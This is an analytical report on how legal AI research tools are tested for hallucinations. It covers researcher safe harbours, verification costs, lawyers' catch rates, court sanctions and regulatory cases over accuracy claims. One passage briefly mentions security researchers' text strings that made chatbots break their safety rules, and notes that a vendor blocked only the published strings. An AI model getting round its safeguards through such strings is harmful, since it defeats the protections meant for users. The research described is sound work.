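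Security is a stronger reason to restrict testing of general chatbots than of legal research tools. A method for bypassing a model's safety rules is useful to criminals as well as researchers, and Longpre and colleagues accept that companies need rules against misuse. Vendors also object when testers use a product outside its intended purpose, as Thomson Reuters did over Ask Practical Law AI. That objection is fair if the vendor has told customers what the product is for.

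Confidentiality is harder to judge. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, notes that pressure to open up to outside scrutiny may make companies examine themselves less rigorously. An engineer might write a franker report if nobody outside the company will read it. But the agency concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may be more forgiving of their own products.

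Most of these reasons support limits on copying and on the number of questions. They are much weaker reasons to ban publishing an error rate, which reveals no licensed text or client data. A vendor could give researchers a test account that allows, say, 2,000 automated questions and returns answers and citations without full documents. LexisNexis could do this under its current terms by giving written permission.

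### What answers alone can't show

A researcher needs only a product's answers to calculate its error rate, but often needs more to explain the errors. One of the Stanford questions was about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, and Lexis+ AI returned a case about deadlines in the tax court. The excerpt of the case given to the language model may have omitted that it concerned tax, or the model may have failed to use that information. Magesh and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not see the excerpt.

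A tester with deeper access could give the model the right passage and ask again. A correct answer would suggest that the search had failed the first time, and a wrong one would suggest that the model was at fault. Customers can try something similar by pasting the passage into their question, but the result is less reliable because the product may run a new search or treat the text differently.

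Refusals are just as hard to explain from outside. When a chatbot doesn't answer, a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut off the answer. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers often can't tell which happened. A refusal counts the same to a buyer whatever the cause, but the developer's engineers have to fix each cause differently.

Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a fix works beyond the published examples. Magesh and colleagues cite security researchers who found strings of text that made chatbots break their safety rules. OpenAI appeared to block the published strings, but one of the researchers said many other strings still worked. A legal vendor could similarly correct only the answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten.

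Asking about ten other fictional judges would be a reasonable check. If the tool got Wilgarten right but failed on most of the others, the repair was probably narrow. The researchers still couldn't see whether an improvement came from the vendor's work or from a newer underlying language model. That matters because the next change of model could bring the errors back.

### Protecting good-faith testers

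Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them under US laws against hacking or breaking copy protection. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to try not to suspend their accounts and to restore any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

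The researchers made the proposal in response to account suspensions they knew of at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect the people involved. In the best-documented case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. It gave no warning or explanation. The artist lost money with each suspension, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

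A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues would limit the legal promise to people who could later show that they had followed the rules. To protect researchers' accounts, they suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or that companies run a fair appeals process. They also argue that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The promises would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

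Longpre and colleagues were mostly concerned with tests that try to make a model produce harmful content. A researcher who asks a legal tool about appeal deadlines is unlikely to break any rule on content, but may well break the rule on automated use. The proposal's sample wording would waive any terms of use that prevented the research, so a legal vendor that adopted it would presumably have to allow some automated questions. A 90-day delay in publishing results would suit accuracy tests less well. It would give a vendor time to respond, which LexisNexis said it never had, but the product might change before the results came out.

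OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour from security research to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. In 2025, several of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes to receive the reports, and a way to share each report with other developers whose systems may have the same flaw. Sharing reports could help in law, where several products may run on the same language model.

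Lawmakers have done less for people who test legal products. In October 2024, the US Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from copy-protection law, rejected one for research on generative AI. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. But that chapter concerns severe risks from the most capable models, so it gives little help to someone counting errors in a legal database. LexisNexis' 2026 terms contain no exception for research.

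### Who could test the products regularly?

Magesh and colleagues suggest the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a model. In its face recognition programme, companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the companies have not seen and publishes the results by company name. NIST gives every product the same test, and no vendor has to trust a competitor's benchmark. Companies take part voluntarily, however, so a public tester might still not cover every product.

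Legal research tools would be harder to test this way. NIST can run a company's face recognition program on its own computers, but Lexis and Westlaw depend on huge databases that change daily, so the tester would have to send its questions to the vendor's live service. The questions would then no longer be secret, and the tester would need new ones for every round. Lawyers would also have to grade the answers, whereas a computer can grade face recognition results if the tester already knows who is in each photograph.

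A consortium that includes vendors is easier to set up, because the vendors can provide access, money and knowledge of what customers ask. But they can also influence which errors count. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund for evaluations, because philanthropic money is unpredictable. Sharing the cost would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company. The fund would protect the results better if the companies had no say in who received the money.

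Published standards can make an evaluator's independence easier to check, for example by requiring it to disclose who paid and who could block publication. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has published one. A network of nine countries and the European Union has also issued guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider task, the outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Following these documents does not give an evaluator permission to test a product such as Westlaw.

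In 2026, the closest things to a standing arrangement for testing legal tools are two private efforts, Vals AI's opt-in reports and the benchmark that Artificial Analysis built with Harvey. First Proof is a more independent example from scientific research. A group of lawyers could similarly write new questions for each round and run the products themselves, but they would need the company's written permission to run a large test on Lexis.

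## Do errors in the tool become errors in the finished work?

A lawyer can correct a tool's mistake before a client or judge sees it, so finished work can have a much lower error rate than the tool. In a randomised trial, law students who used a legal research tool submitted about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. But in a 2025 simulation, doctors fixed only about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI drafts of messages to patients. Nobody has published a comparable figure for practising lawyers using the main research products.

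### Dahn's argument about harm

Two months after Stanford's Westlaw results appeared, Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters argued that a single error rate lumps together mistakes that do very different amounts of harm. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, sorted them into three types:

- A correct answer with a wrong reference. Dahn considered the risk low, because a lawyer who opens the cited case will see that it does not support the point.
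- A correct answer with a wrong statement in it. Dahn thought these were often obvious, as when four paragraphs give one rule and the fifth gives another.
- An answer that is entirely wrong. Dahn called these "quite rare" in the company's tests but more dangerous, because nothing in the answer looks wrong and the cited sources don't always reveal the mistake.

Dahn compared AI answers to treatises, which lawyers find useful even though they are sometimes wrong or out of date. Lawyers know to read the cases and statutes before relying on a treatise. Before launching AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters asked attorneys whether it should wait until the tool was perfect. Most wanted it immediately and said they would never trust an AI answer without checking it. Dahn concluded that lawyers would still need to check every answer even if errors fell to 1%.

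Dahn is right that harm varies. Stanford's hallucination rate counts a misplaced citation the same as a reversed holding. But Dahn published no count for any of his three types of error, so customers could not tell how many of Westlaw's errors were harmless. He had also come to prefer the word "errors" to "hallucinations", because customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question as about fabricated ones.

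### What reading the cited law can catch

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the kind of error that Dahn had in mind. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, the Westlaw and Lexis tools might answer that the courts are split and cite a case. The answer sounds reasonable, but the case does not match the tool's account of it. The defender could catch the error by reading the case, though this took time.

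Other errors need different checks. The table combines a list from Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, with the distinction between errors of commission and omission that James Bryan Williams draws in *From Process to Evidence*.

| Error | What reveals it | Does reading the cited cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | Looking up the citation | Yes, because there is nothing to read |
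| Real case that does not support the point | A careful reading | Yes |
| Overturned case | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Not reliably |
| Missing case or statute | A fresh search | Rarely |
| Weak argument or needless concession | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No |

An experienced specialist reviewing an answer may notice that a leading case is missing, but a lawyer new to the area probably won't. Williams argues that review cannot reveal an omission even in principle, because nothing in the text points to what is absent, but that is a little too strong.

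Software helps most with the errors that are already easiest to find. Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI systems check citations in legal briefs. The most sensitive system found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. According to *From Process to Evidence*, the systems reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented holdings.

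### Does checking use up the time saved?

Magesh and colleagues point out that if lawyers must verify every proposition and citation, they lose much of the time the tools are supposed to save. Some legal scholars call this the "verification-value paradox". Dahn replies that a tool is still worth using if it shortens the research as a whole or brings up an issue the lawyer would have missed.

Both sides could be right, depending on what checking involves. Suppose a question takes an hour by hand, with 40 minutes spent finding the law and 20 minutes reading it. If the tool finds the law in two minutes and the lawyer reads the same cases, the work takes 22 minutes, a saving of 38. If the lawyer also spends 25 minutes searching for anything the tool missed, the saving drops to 13. Dahn's case is strongest when the lawyer would have read the cited cases anyway and can trust the search to be fairly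 complete. Poor retrieval contributed to many of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations in Stanford's tests, so it is doubtful that lawyers could trust its search that far, at least in the 2024 product.

### How many errors survive

The share of answers that are still wrong after checking is:

Surviving errors = tool's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If a tool gets 20% of its answers wrong and its users catch 90% of the errors, 2% of answers stay wrong (20% × 0.1). If the company halves the error rate to 10%, but users check less carefully and catch only 60% of the errors, 4% stay wrong (10% × 0.4), twice as many as before. To keep that share at or below 2%, users would have to catch at least 80% of the errors.

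The catch rate can fall even if users stay just as careful. Suppose 100 answers contain 16 fabricated cases and four misread ones. A lawyer catches all the fabrications and two of the misreadings, or 90% of the errors, so two survive. The company then eliminates every fabrication. The tool's error rate drops from 20% to 4%, but the lawyer now catches only half of the errors, and the same two survive.

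Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out how long a rational person would check. In this model, an independent researcher's adaptation of older mathematics for search problems, q is the share of drafts with an error and κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing one costs c minutes later on. The best checking time is:

Checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

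Below the threshold q†, checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which puts q† at 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Tool's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A more accurate tool saves this user time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the tool's error rate falls below the threshold. Making errors easier to find improves quality more. If κ fell to 2.5 minutes, only 0.42% of drafts would stay wrong.

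The model also gives a way to test Dahn's remark about a 1% error rate. If a missed error means 100 minutes of lost time, as it might in a rough internal note, checking is worthwhile only above a 5.6% error rate, so a 1% rate does not justify it. If a missed error means 100 hours of lost time, which is plausible for a court filing, the lawyer should spend about 12 minutes checking every draft. Leaving professional duties aside, Dahn's rule is therefore sound for filings but too strict for some other work.

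All this assumes that the user knows the tool's error rate. If the true rate is above 8.5%, someone who thinks it is ten times lower will save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors resurface. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review AI-written briefs containing figures from company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The reviewer's instructions included explicit costs, so the experiment supports the logic of the calculation but doesn't show how much less people would check.

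### The trial with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured finished work directly. In October and early November 2024, they gave 127 law students six assignments that a junior lawyer might get, including a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. The students used Vincent AI (vLex's retrieval-based legal tool), o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons before answering) or no AI.

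A computer assigned each student to one of three groups. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), every group did the same six assignments but rotated through the three conditions, so each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the overall quality score was the average of these five scores. The students themselves reported how long they took.

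The table uses the results in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) and the count for students without AI from a vLex press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on four of the six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
| Time saved on five of the six | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

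Much of the quality gain came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, which accounted for three of the five scores. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear improvement came with o1-preview, on an assignment that required students to analyse a single document. The trial gives little evidence that AI reduced legal mistakes, although a buyer who reads only that it raised "quality" could easily assume so.

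If every student finished every assignment, each condition produced 254 submissions. That gives about 1.2 hallucinations per 100 submissions with Vincent AI, 1.6 without AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. vLex advertised that Vincent AI, its tool, produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans, but the difference between its three and the humans' four is too small to be meaningful. The preprint abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* more carefully calls the two amounts roughly the same. Even the gap between Vincent AI's three and o1-preview's 11 is only suggestive, because if the two tools were equally reliable, chance would split 14 hallucinations at least that unevenly about 6% of the time.

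These results favour Dahn's view that a tool can be imperfect without making the finished work worse. But Schwarcz and colleagues counted hallucinations only after the students had edited the answers, and the published summaries don't give the number the tools originally produced. Vincent AI may have made few errors, or the students may have caught many. The trial therefore can't be used to calculate the catch rate in the formula above.

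The trial has other limits. Students who know a professor will grade their work may check it more carefully than a busy lawyer would, or they may check it less skilfully. The researchers registered the trial more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration protects less against selective reporting than Stanford's preregistered questions did. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the work. The tools are also two years old.

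Later trials suggest that the effect depends on the task and the person. According to TaxProf Blog, Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) that using AI early in a project improved weak first drafts but made the best ones worse. An average could hide both effects. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool for reviewing debt cases in which the court may rule against a defendant who never responded. People who used the tool worked faster and more accurately. It highlights and cites the relevant passages, which may have made errors easier to check, as Lijo's model would predict.

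### How well do professionals spot errors?

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting known errors in AI drafts and checking which ones remain after editing. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors each reviewed AI replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix the problem adequately, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unchanged.

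The doctors therefore caught only 25% to 35% of the errors. Since 22% of the drafts were faulty, roughly 14% to 17% of all the replies would have gone out with a serious problem. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Four faulty drafts are too few to give a precise catch rate for medicine, but the study shows that qualified people can miss most errors while feeling comfortable with the tool.

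*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes in its survey of human reviewers that omissions in this study were not noticeably harder to catch than factual errors. That goes against Williams's sharp distinction, though a short reply to a patient is much easier to judge for completeness than a survey of case law. The paper also cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions in medical notes with the source document beside them. AI reviewers did no better in the paper's own tests, where the best method caught little more than a third of the notes with an omission without raising too many false alarms.

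People catch many more errors in some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of AI-drafted discharge notes, five of six physicians removed the one invented detail, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. The least experienced physician left it in. The 90% catch rate in the example above is achievable, but nobody should assume it without testing.

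Seeing a wrong answer can also be worse than seeing none. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Many of them would have reached the right answer without help. The surviving-errors formula misses this effect because it counts the errors people fail to remove but not the correct judgments they abandon after seeing a wrong suggestion.

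### What court records add

The lawyers Dahn consulted said they would always check AI answers, but court records show that some lawyers don't. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented (*Mata v. Avianca*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, later began compiling similar decisions from around the world. By November 2026, according to Hicks, Charlotin's database contained more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

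Dahn argued that *Mata* can't be the standard for judging products like Westlaw, because the lawyer never read the cases he cited. That is fair to Westlaw, which had nothing to do with the brief. But legal tools don't stop lawyers from citing cases they haven't read. In *U.S. v. Farris*, the April 2026 appeal that LLRX describes, the faulty brief came from Thomson Reuters's own CoCounsel. *From Process to Evidence* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 Mississippi decision in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently.

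Charlotin's database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It also includes a false citation only if the person filing it misses the error, an opponent or judge notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Fabricated cases are far more likely to end up in the database than subtle misreadings of real ones, and an error in private advice may never reach a court.

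For the same reason, growth in the database does not show that AI tools are getting worse. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, in which detection software flagged AI-written text in about 1% of the complaints in 2023 and 18% in 2026. If fabrications found in such complaints had risen tenfold over the same period, the rate per AI-assisted complaint would have fallen by 44%. Better detection of fabrications could also raise the count.

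### The KPMG report

Firms that sell careful checking as a service also miss errors in their own work. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents, which it withdrew in June 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the report's claims about them were wrong. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, attributed the errors to AI hallucination.

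GPTZero also checked the report's 45 citations. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the findings, says five pointed to genuine sources, 28 had altered titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify. Since the vague citations may still refer to real sources, the count shows only that at least 28 of the 45 (62%) were faulty. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding AI errors, but the organisations' denials don't depend on its software.

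These figures describe one finished document, so they don't measure the error rate of the tool KPMG's staff used or how many mistakes the staff removed before publication. The report stayed online for about eight months, which shows how long errors can last when readers trust the publisher.

ChatGPT and Gemini had already picked up false claims from the report, according to InternetUA. A user who followed a chatbot's link to KPMG would have found a real document that supported the false claim. Dahn's advice to read the source works better in law, where the text of a statute or judgment is the authority, than in business research, where the source can be wrong.

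### The evidence lawyers would need

Under professional rules, how much checking lawyers should do depends on the tool. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI allows less verification where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis" for relying on the results. New York's court system adopted a policy, effective June 1, 2026, that includes a model rule judges can impose. The rule requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review the filing carefully.

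Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers can't follow such rules properly without knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Outside tests have mostly measured how often tools fail. Courts and bar associations prescribe training, checklists and human review in place of evidence on severity and detection. New York's guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, though they have little time or money to do so.

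Williams contrasts this with e-discovery, where software sorts a fixed collection of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Lawyers can label a sample, calculate how many relevant documents the software missed and show the result to a judge, and courts have accepted such evidence for more than a decade. Williams thinks these statistics don't carry over to generated documents, because each one is unique. That overstates the problem, since Stanford's graders judged hundreds of unique answers and still got a usable rate. A lawyer can use such a rate to help decide how long to spend checking a brief, though not to determine whether that particular brief is wrong.

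Researchers could measure the missing figure, how often lawyers catch a tool's errors, by repeating Biro and colleagues' experiment with practising lawyers. They would plant fabricated cases, misread holdings, overruled authorities and omissions in answers from a current tool, give the lawyers a realistic deadline, and record which errors survived and how long the checking took. They could also tell some of the lawyers that the tool was more accurate than it is, to find out whether people reduce their scrutiny as much as Lijo's AI reviewer did.

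## What happens when an accuracy claim reaches a regulator?

Most buyers can't run their own experiments, so they rely on the vendor's advertised accuracy. US regulators can challenge an accuracy claim without measuring the product's error rate. Between September 2024 and August 2025, they settled three such cases. Pieces Technologies had advertised a tiny hallucination rate for its summaries of hospital patients' records, Workado had claimed 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text, and DoNotPay had sold a "robot lawyer". None of the companies admitted wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the claims were false.

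### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handled the Workado and DoNotPay cases, enforces a federal law against deceptive business practices. The law requires advertisers to have adequate evidence before they make an objective claim, meaning one that can be checked. Workado called its detector "one of the most trusted", which is too vague to test, and also said it was 98.3% accurate. The FTC charged the company only over the accuracy figure.

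A company must have evidence for an accuracy claim when it makes the claim. A company that guesses a figure has broken the rule even if a later test confirms the figure. The FTC can therefore succeed by showing either that the claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked the evidence for it. Lack of evidence is often easier to show, because the agency can examine the company's files instead of testing its product.

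The FTC's *Decision and Order* against DoNotPay defines adequate evidence, and the Workado order uses nearly the same words. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate tests objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as reliable. The company must also weigh its evidence against all other relevant evidence, so it can't cite one good result and ignore several bad ones.

### Pieces Technologies: fewer than 1 in 100,000

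Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for the staff. In August 2023, it announced that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and that it guaranteed its low rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It later advertised a rate below 1 per 100,000, a limit 100 times lower.

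The two claims were easy to confuse because they differed only by a percentage sign. The 2023 announcement gave the rate as "<.001", while the National Law Review reports the later rate as less than 0.001%.

Pieces had built its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity, and its advertised rate covered only the severe ones. Suppose that clinicians find 2,000 false statements in 100,000 summaries, and that 50 of these could change a patient's treatment. The rate is 50 per 100,000 if "severe" means "could change treatment", but it might be zero if "severe" means "could kill the patient". A hospital that saw only the advertised rate could not tell which definition Pieces had used.

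The Texas Attorney General announced the agreement on September 18, 2024, in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the investigation concluded that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have misled hospitals. The Attorney General did not publish a corrected error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the actual rate was slightly above the claimed one or hundreds of times higher.

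Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the press release had misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention safety and imposed no financial penalty. Pieces pointed out that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had to invent one. But the lack of a common standard also made it more important for hospitals to have a clear definition.

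Under the agreement, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limitations and uses that could harm patients. Under *Voluntary Compliance* in the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a court must approve agreements of this kind. This one lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the Attorney General to end it after one year.

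By the 3/n rule, supporting the advertised rate would take a sample of about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than that by August 2023, but someone would have had to compare each summary in the sample with the patient's record.

In the 2023 announcement, a doctor at one of the hospitals cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made to the summaries. Few edits could mean that the summaries had few errors or that busy staff missed them. In the study by Biro and colleagues, most of the doctors who reviewed faulty AI messages missed the errors.

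### Workado: a figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its AI Content Detector to marketers, students and other writers for up to $49 a month. It claimed that it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries, and that the tool could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado alleges that the company did not build or adjust the model it used, and never tested whether the model worked on its customers' writing. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting AI-written academic text, then posted it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' results on academic text, though the students had also published much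 worse results on other text.

| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Accuracy, as Workado advertised it | 98.3% |
| Non-academic | Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text | 74.5% |
| Non-academic | Share of AI-written text that the model caught | 53.2% |

Workado took its accuracy figure from a real measurement but applied it to text that the measurement did not cover. The students' page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 98.2% accuracy on research abstracts. On non-academic text, the error rate was at least 25.5%, about 15 times the 1.7% that the advertisement implied.

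When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it contrasted the advertised 98% accuracy with the 53% found by "independent testing". That comparison is misleading. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model themselves and tested it rather than Workado's product. The 53% is also the share of AI-written text that the model caught. The accuracy figure comparable to the advertised 98% is 74.5%.

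If half of the non-academic texts came from AI, and both results came from the same test, the model's accuracy on human writing would have been:

(74.5% − 0.5 × 53.2%) / 0.5 = 95.8%

The detector would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts and missed nearly half of the AI-written ones. The first figure matters most to a student facing a false accusation. The complaint says the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy, but less fair for human writing, because a coin toss would wrongly flag half of it.

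Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars it from advertising how well any of its AI detectors work unless it has adequate, up-to-date evidence each time it makes the claim. Workado must keep its test data and record why the data suits the way customers use the product. It also had to email its subscribers about the case. The order required no payment and lasts at least 20 years.

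The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector, and another advocacy group made a similar request. The FTC declined. It agreed that evidence "can include independent testing", but thought the duty to have reliable evidence was enough. Workado can therefore support its next claim with internal tests, and the order does not require it to publish them.

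### DoNotPay: no tests to cite

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The service offered to write "ironclad" demand letters, prepare claims for small claims courts and draft contracts. Its website also carried a quotation that compared it favourably with human lawyers. DoNotPay credited the quotation to the Los Angeles Times, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site for young contributors.

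According to the FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay, the company had never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. It had not hired any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features, and its staff had not tested most of the documents and advice those features produced. One feature asked assault victims for only a "short phrase" about the incident, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Customers complained that the service overlooked important legal issues and produced documents they could not use.

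The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's comparison of its service with a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsupported, which left open how good the service was. It also alleged that other claims were false, including the claim that DoNotPay could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

After the State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay, the company's chief executive promised the Bar in January 2022 to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. The FTC found that the company was still using the phrase in 2023, including after the Bar had sent a cease-and-desist notice.

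DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges. The final order, which the FTC approved 5–0 in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from claiming, without adequate evidence, that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional. When a commenter asked the FTC to require a warning that the legal advice might be wrong, the FTC refused, citing the general ban on unsupported claims.

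A comparison with lawyers would need blind grading like Vals AI's and would have to cover the work DoNotPay advertised, because good marks for legal research would not show that a program writes good demand letters.

The FTC acted against DoNotPay under Lina Khan, a Democratic appointee, and against Workado under Andrew Ferguson, a Republican appointee. Appointees of both parties have therefore supported the basic rule, though each order binds only the company it names and that company's successors.

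### What an outside test can prove

An outside test is most useful against a claim that closely matches what it measured. The students' results hurt Workado because the company had taken its own number from the same source. A single confirmed failure can also refute an absolute promise, such as Casetext's about CoCounsel, but only if the test covers the product in question, and Magesh and colleagues did not test CoCounsel.

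A specific error rate is harder to refute. Finding severe errors in 2% of a hospital's summaries is good evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 only if the outsider and the vendor define "severe" in roughly the same way and divide by the same total. Both figures must also cover the same version of the product and the same type of work. A vendor whose claim was about its customers' typical questions could also reply that Stanford measured something else by using deliberately hard questions.

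An outside test also can't show what evidence a company had when it published a claim, but regulators can demand those records. Both FTC orders require the companies to produce documents within ten days of a written request and to keep any test or complaint that calls an advertised claim into question. They would therefore have to keep a critical outside study even if they thought it was wrong. FTC staff may also pose as customers, so they can test a product without the vendor's invitation.

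The FTC's standard gives buyers less information than an independent study would. A company can satisfy it with sound internal tests and advertise only the final percentage. The Texas agreement helps buyers more, because Pieces has to explain its metric or submit to an outside audit. A similar rule for legal research tools would have required a vendor to define "hallucination" next to its slogan.

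### Suits by competitors

Companies can also sue each other over exaggerated accuracy claims. Magesh and colleagues suggest that legal AI vendors could face claims under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising. A research company that lost sales because a rival had exaggerated its accuracy could seek damages. Misled customers can't sue under this section, although the researchers write that they could. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law protects commercial interests in sales or reputation, not buyers misled by an advertisement. A law firm that bought a disappointing tool would need another legal basis to sue.

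A competitor suing under the Lanham Act would need an outside measurement more than the FTC does, because it generally has to prove that the advertisement is false or misleading. Showing that the advertiser lacked evidence is not usually enough. DoNotPay's failure to run tests might therefore have been less decisive in a rival's lawsuit. But if an advertisement says that tests prove a claim, the plaintiff can attack the tests.

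A competitor suing a vendor over an advertised accuracy claim could run its own study, but a court would have reason to look for bias in the questions and grading. A preregistered university study would be more convincing if it covered the version on sale when the advertisement ran. Once the suit is under way, the competitor can also demand the vendor's internal test results, which outside researchers cannot do. But suing would risk a countersuit over the competitor's own advertising, which may strongly deter companies in a market where several have made similar promises about hallucinations.

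## What can an outside error rate show about a safety claim?

Regulators can ask what evidence a company had for a claim, but outside researchers usually have only the product's answers. How much they can learn from an error rate depends on what the company promised. One confirmed error disproves a promise that a tool never makes things up. A company needs more evidence to show that errors are rarer than some figure, that its product makes fewer errors than a rival's, or that a particular safeguard reduces errors. An error rate can't show that a whole system is safe, because the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test.

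### "Never" and "rarely"

A researcher can refute a claim that errors never happen with a single counterexample, but other people must be able to verify it and it must count as an error under the company's own definition. The Wilgarten answer, for instance, did not refute LexisNexis's promise about linked citations.

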